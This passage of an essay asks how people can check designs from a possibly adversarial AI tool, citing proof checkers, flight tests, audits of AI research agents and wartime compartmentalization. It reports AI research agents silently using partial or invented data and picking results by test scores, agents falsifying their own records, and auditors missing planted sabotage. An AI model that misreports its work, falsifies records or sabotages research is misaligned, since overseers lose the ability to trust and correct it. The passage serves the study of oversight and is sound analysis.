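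Yudkowsky's argument about checking is strongest when the only way to judge a design is to understand it completely, which isn't always the case. Soviet physicists repeated the American calculations in much less time than they would have needed to find the design themselves, so checking can be much easier than inventing. But they were about as good at physics as the people whose work they were checking. Yudkowsky is concerned with a designer far more capable than its reviewers, and neither the Soviet program nor the Manhattan Project provides much evidence about that situation.

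The two men also have different projects in mind. A drug or a bridge can be valuable without ending the danger from AI, and Yudkowsky could accept that people will check many such designs successfully. He would add, much as Soares did, that somebody else might meanwhile build a system nobody can control. He could be right about that even if every check succeeded.

### Which results people can check cheaply

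Mathematics has the clearest example of a quick, decisive check. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can read, and a proof checker accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. Checking may take minutes even if finding the proof took years, and the result doesn't depend on the motives of whoever found it. A hostile tool could withhold a proof or waste people's time, but it couldn't make a sound checker accept a false one.

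People must still decide whether the theorem covers the conditions the design will face. A proof that the switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank would work safely at 28 volts could have been correct, but it wouldn't have protected the crew, because the launch site used 65 volts. Large designs depend on many such assumptions about materials, loads and operators, and a proof checker can't check whether they are true.

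Other results need judgment because unsound reasoning can still produce a correct answer. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 argument against judging AI scientists only by their results, describes 28 attempts by AI agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In eight attempts, the results looked right, but the reasoning behind them failed when conditions changed. An examiner who compared those results with the known answer would probably have accepted them. New research has no known answer to check against, and a designer who applied the same reasoning elsewhere could get a wrong result without any warning.

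A full trial avoids many of these difficulties, because the people running it don't need to understand how each part came about. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, announced an experimental flight vehicle called Aires Tide. According to NNSA (2026), engineers used AI, powerful computers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost. The flight tested the vehicle itself, so an AI tool could not have made it fly by persuading the engineers that it would. A fault that appeared only in other conditions could still have gone undetected, as the Saturn V's faults did on its first flight.

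The department can't check its work on warheads so directly. Scientific American reports that the new data for the Genesis Mission will not come from nuclear tests, at least for now. Scientists instead film imploding mock materials with X-ray machines and combine what they learn with computer simulations and records of past tests. The Trinity test let Groves and Oppenheimer confirm that thousands of contributions worked together without having to judge each one. Their successors have to judge much more of the work indirectly, and they plan to use AI to help with the experiments and the old records.

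The proposal to cut back on qualification testing is especially important if the design tool may be adversarial. If AI improves the simulations and catches defects during manufacturing, the department may be right that it needs fewer tests afterward. But a physical test on a finished material provides evidence that doesn't come from the AI system, so each test the department drops leaves it relying more on the system's output. That could be a good trade if the only concern is accidental faults, which better monitoring should reduce, but a bad one if the tool is adversarial. An estimate based only on past accidents wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

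### Audits with and without the work records

If a reviewer can't repeat a piece of research or test its result, the next best option may be to look at how the researcher did it. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests how much this helps with research done by AI. It studies two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can run machine learning experiments and write papers about them with little or no human help.

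Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training. Each example was a row of colored shapes, which was acceptable if it satisfied a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to treat the puzzle as a research problem and find a good method of predicting which rows were acceptable.

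When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 sets of test problems, more than 80 percent of its choices came from the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easier sets once it could see the best previous scores. Both systems often used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in their papers.

The most serious fault was in how the systems chose which results to report. A researcher should choose a method before testing it on fresh data, because a method chosen for its score on that data will look better than it really is. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results and secretly reversed their rankings on the fresh data. If the systems had ignored those scores, as they should have, their choices wouldn't have changed. But after the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the candidate that had done best in development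 only 43.5 percent of the time, down from 78.5 percent, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst one almost half the time.

The cause was a flaw in how people had built the systems. The component that scored the candidates could see their results on the fresh data and rewarded good results. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that either system was deliberately manipulating its measurements. The faults still had some of the same effects as dishonesty, because the finished papers looked rigorous but left out what a reader needed to know.

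The researchers then built an AI auditor and gave it a mixture of sound and faulty research. With only the finished paper, it classified 53.7 percent of cases correctly, barely better than chance. When it also had the records of each step and the computer code, it got 81.5 percent right. The records can reveal selective reporting, for example. A paper that presents one good result looks the same whether the system ran one experiment or fifty, but the records show how many it ran.

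The improvement is large, though the auditor was still wrong nearly one time in five. Its task was also easier than a real auditor's would be. It looked for five kinds of fault, with rules written for each, and the researchers had planted some of the examples because those faults rarely or never occurred naturally. Luo and colleagues warn that the method may not work against unfamiliar or adversarial misuse, particularly if the records don't show it.

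All of this also depends on the records being true, because an auditor who carefully reads a false record may end up more confident than one who never saw it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their records, and staff at the aluminum company in Oregon falsified test results for 19 years.

Deliberate sabotage seems harder to detect than honest faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for a hostile AI, and auditors struggled to tell the sabotaged research from the honest research.

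Giving human checkers AI tools doesn't always help. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams checking whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without it. The study covers only one field and one kind of check, and newer models may do better, but it gives some reason to doubt that a project can make up for having fewer human checkers by giving the rest better tools.

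In practice, people may read very few of the records. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies review less than 0.01 percent of what their own AI agents do, and leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems. Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how review could get worse in academic publishing. As research becomes easier to produce, reviewers have more to read and more reason to rely on superficial signs of quality, which gives authors more reason to produce work that merely looks good. The model doesn't predict that this will happen, and its numbers are illustrative. But a laboratory that buys AI tools to produce more designs, without hiring anyone to check them, would be under similar pressure.

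### What compartmentalization does to a tool

Groves limited what each worker knew so that a spy would have less to steal. The same rule could limit the harm an adversarial tool could do by making sabotage harder to hide. To choose a damaging fault that will escape notice, a saboteur needs to know what the part is for, what the rest of the system can tolerate, and which tests the part must pass. A tool given only one calculation has little of this information. It could still give a wrong answer, but that answer would be more like a random fault, which ordinary tests are good at finding.

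Withholding information protects less if the tool can infer what was withheld. A machinist at Oak Ridge had no way to look up what the plant was making, but a modern AI model was trained on a great deal of physics and engineering and may recognize a part from its dimensions. Dividing the parts among several copies of the model helps less than dividing them among people, because each copy starts with the same knowledge and the same hidden goals, if it has any.

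Compartmentalization also makes some faults harder to find. Two parts can each meet their own specification and still fail together, as the heater and its switches did on Apollo 13. A reviewer who sees only one part can't notice this, however careful or loyal they are. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts, since ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. This is why Low wanted so few connections between Apollo's spacecraft and its rocket.

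Someone therefore has to see how the parts fit together. In Drexler's arrangement, people do this with help from AI critics. The critics can't judge whether two parts fit without knowing about both, so the more useful they are, the less compartmentalized they can be. Oppenheimer faced much the same problem with the weekly colloquium.

The Genesis Mission mostly favors connection. The department wants a single platform that links supercomputers, laboratories and data from every major field of science. For fusion energy, it argues that isolated trial and error can't cope with six areas of research that all affect one another. For weapons materials, it wants one workflow to run from the first formulation to final production. Szilard made the same complaints about compartmentalization, and they are reasonable if the tools are trustworthy. But an AI system at the center of such a workflow could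 have more information about the whole project than any of the scientists who review its results.
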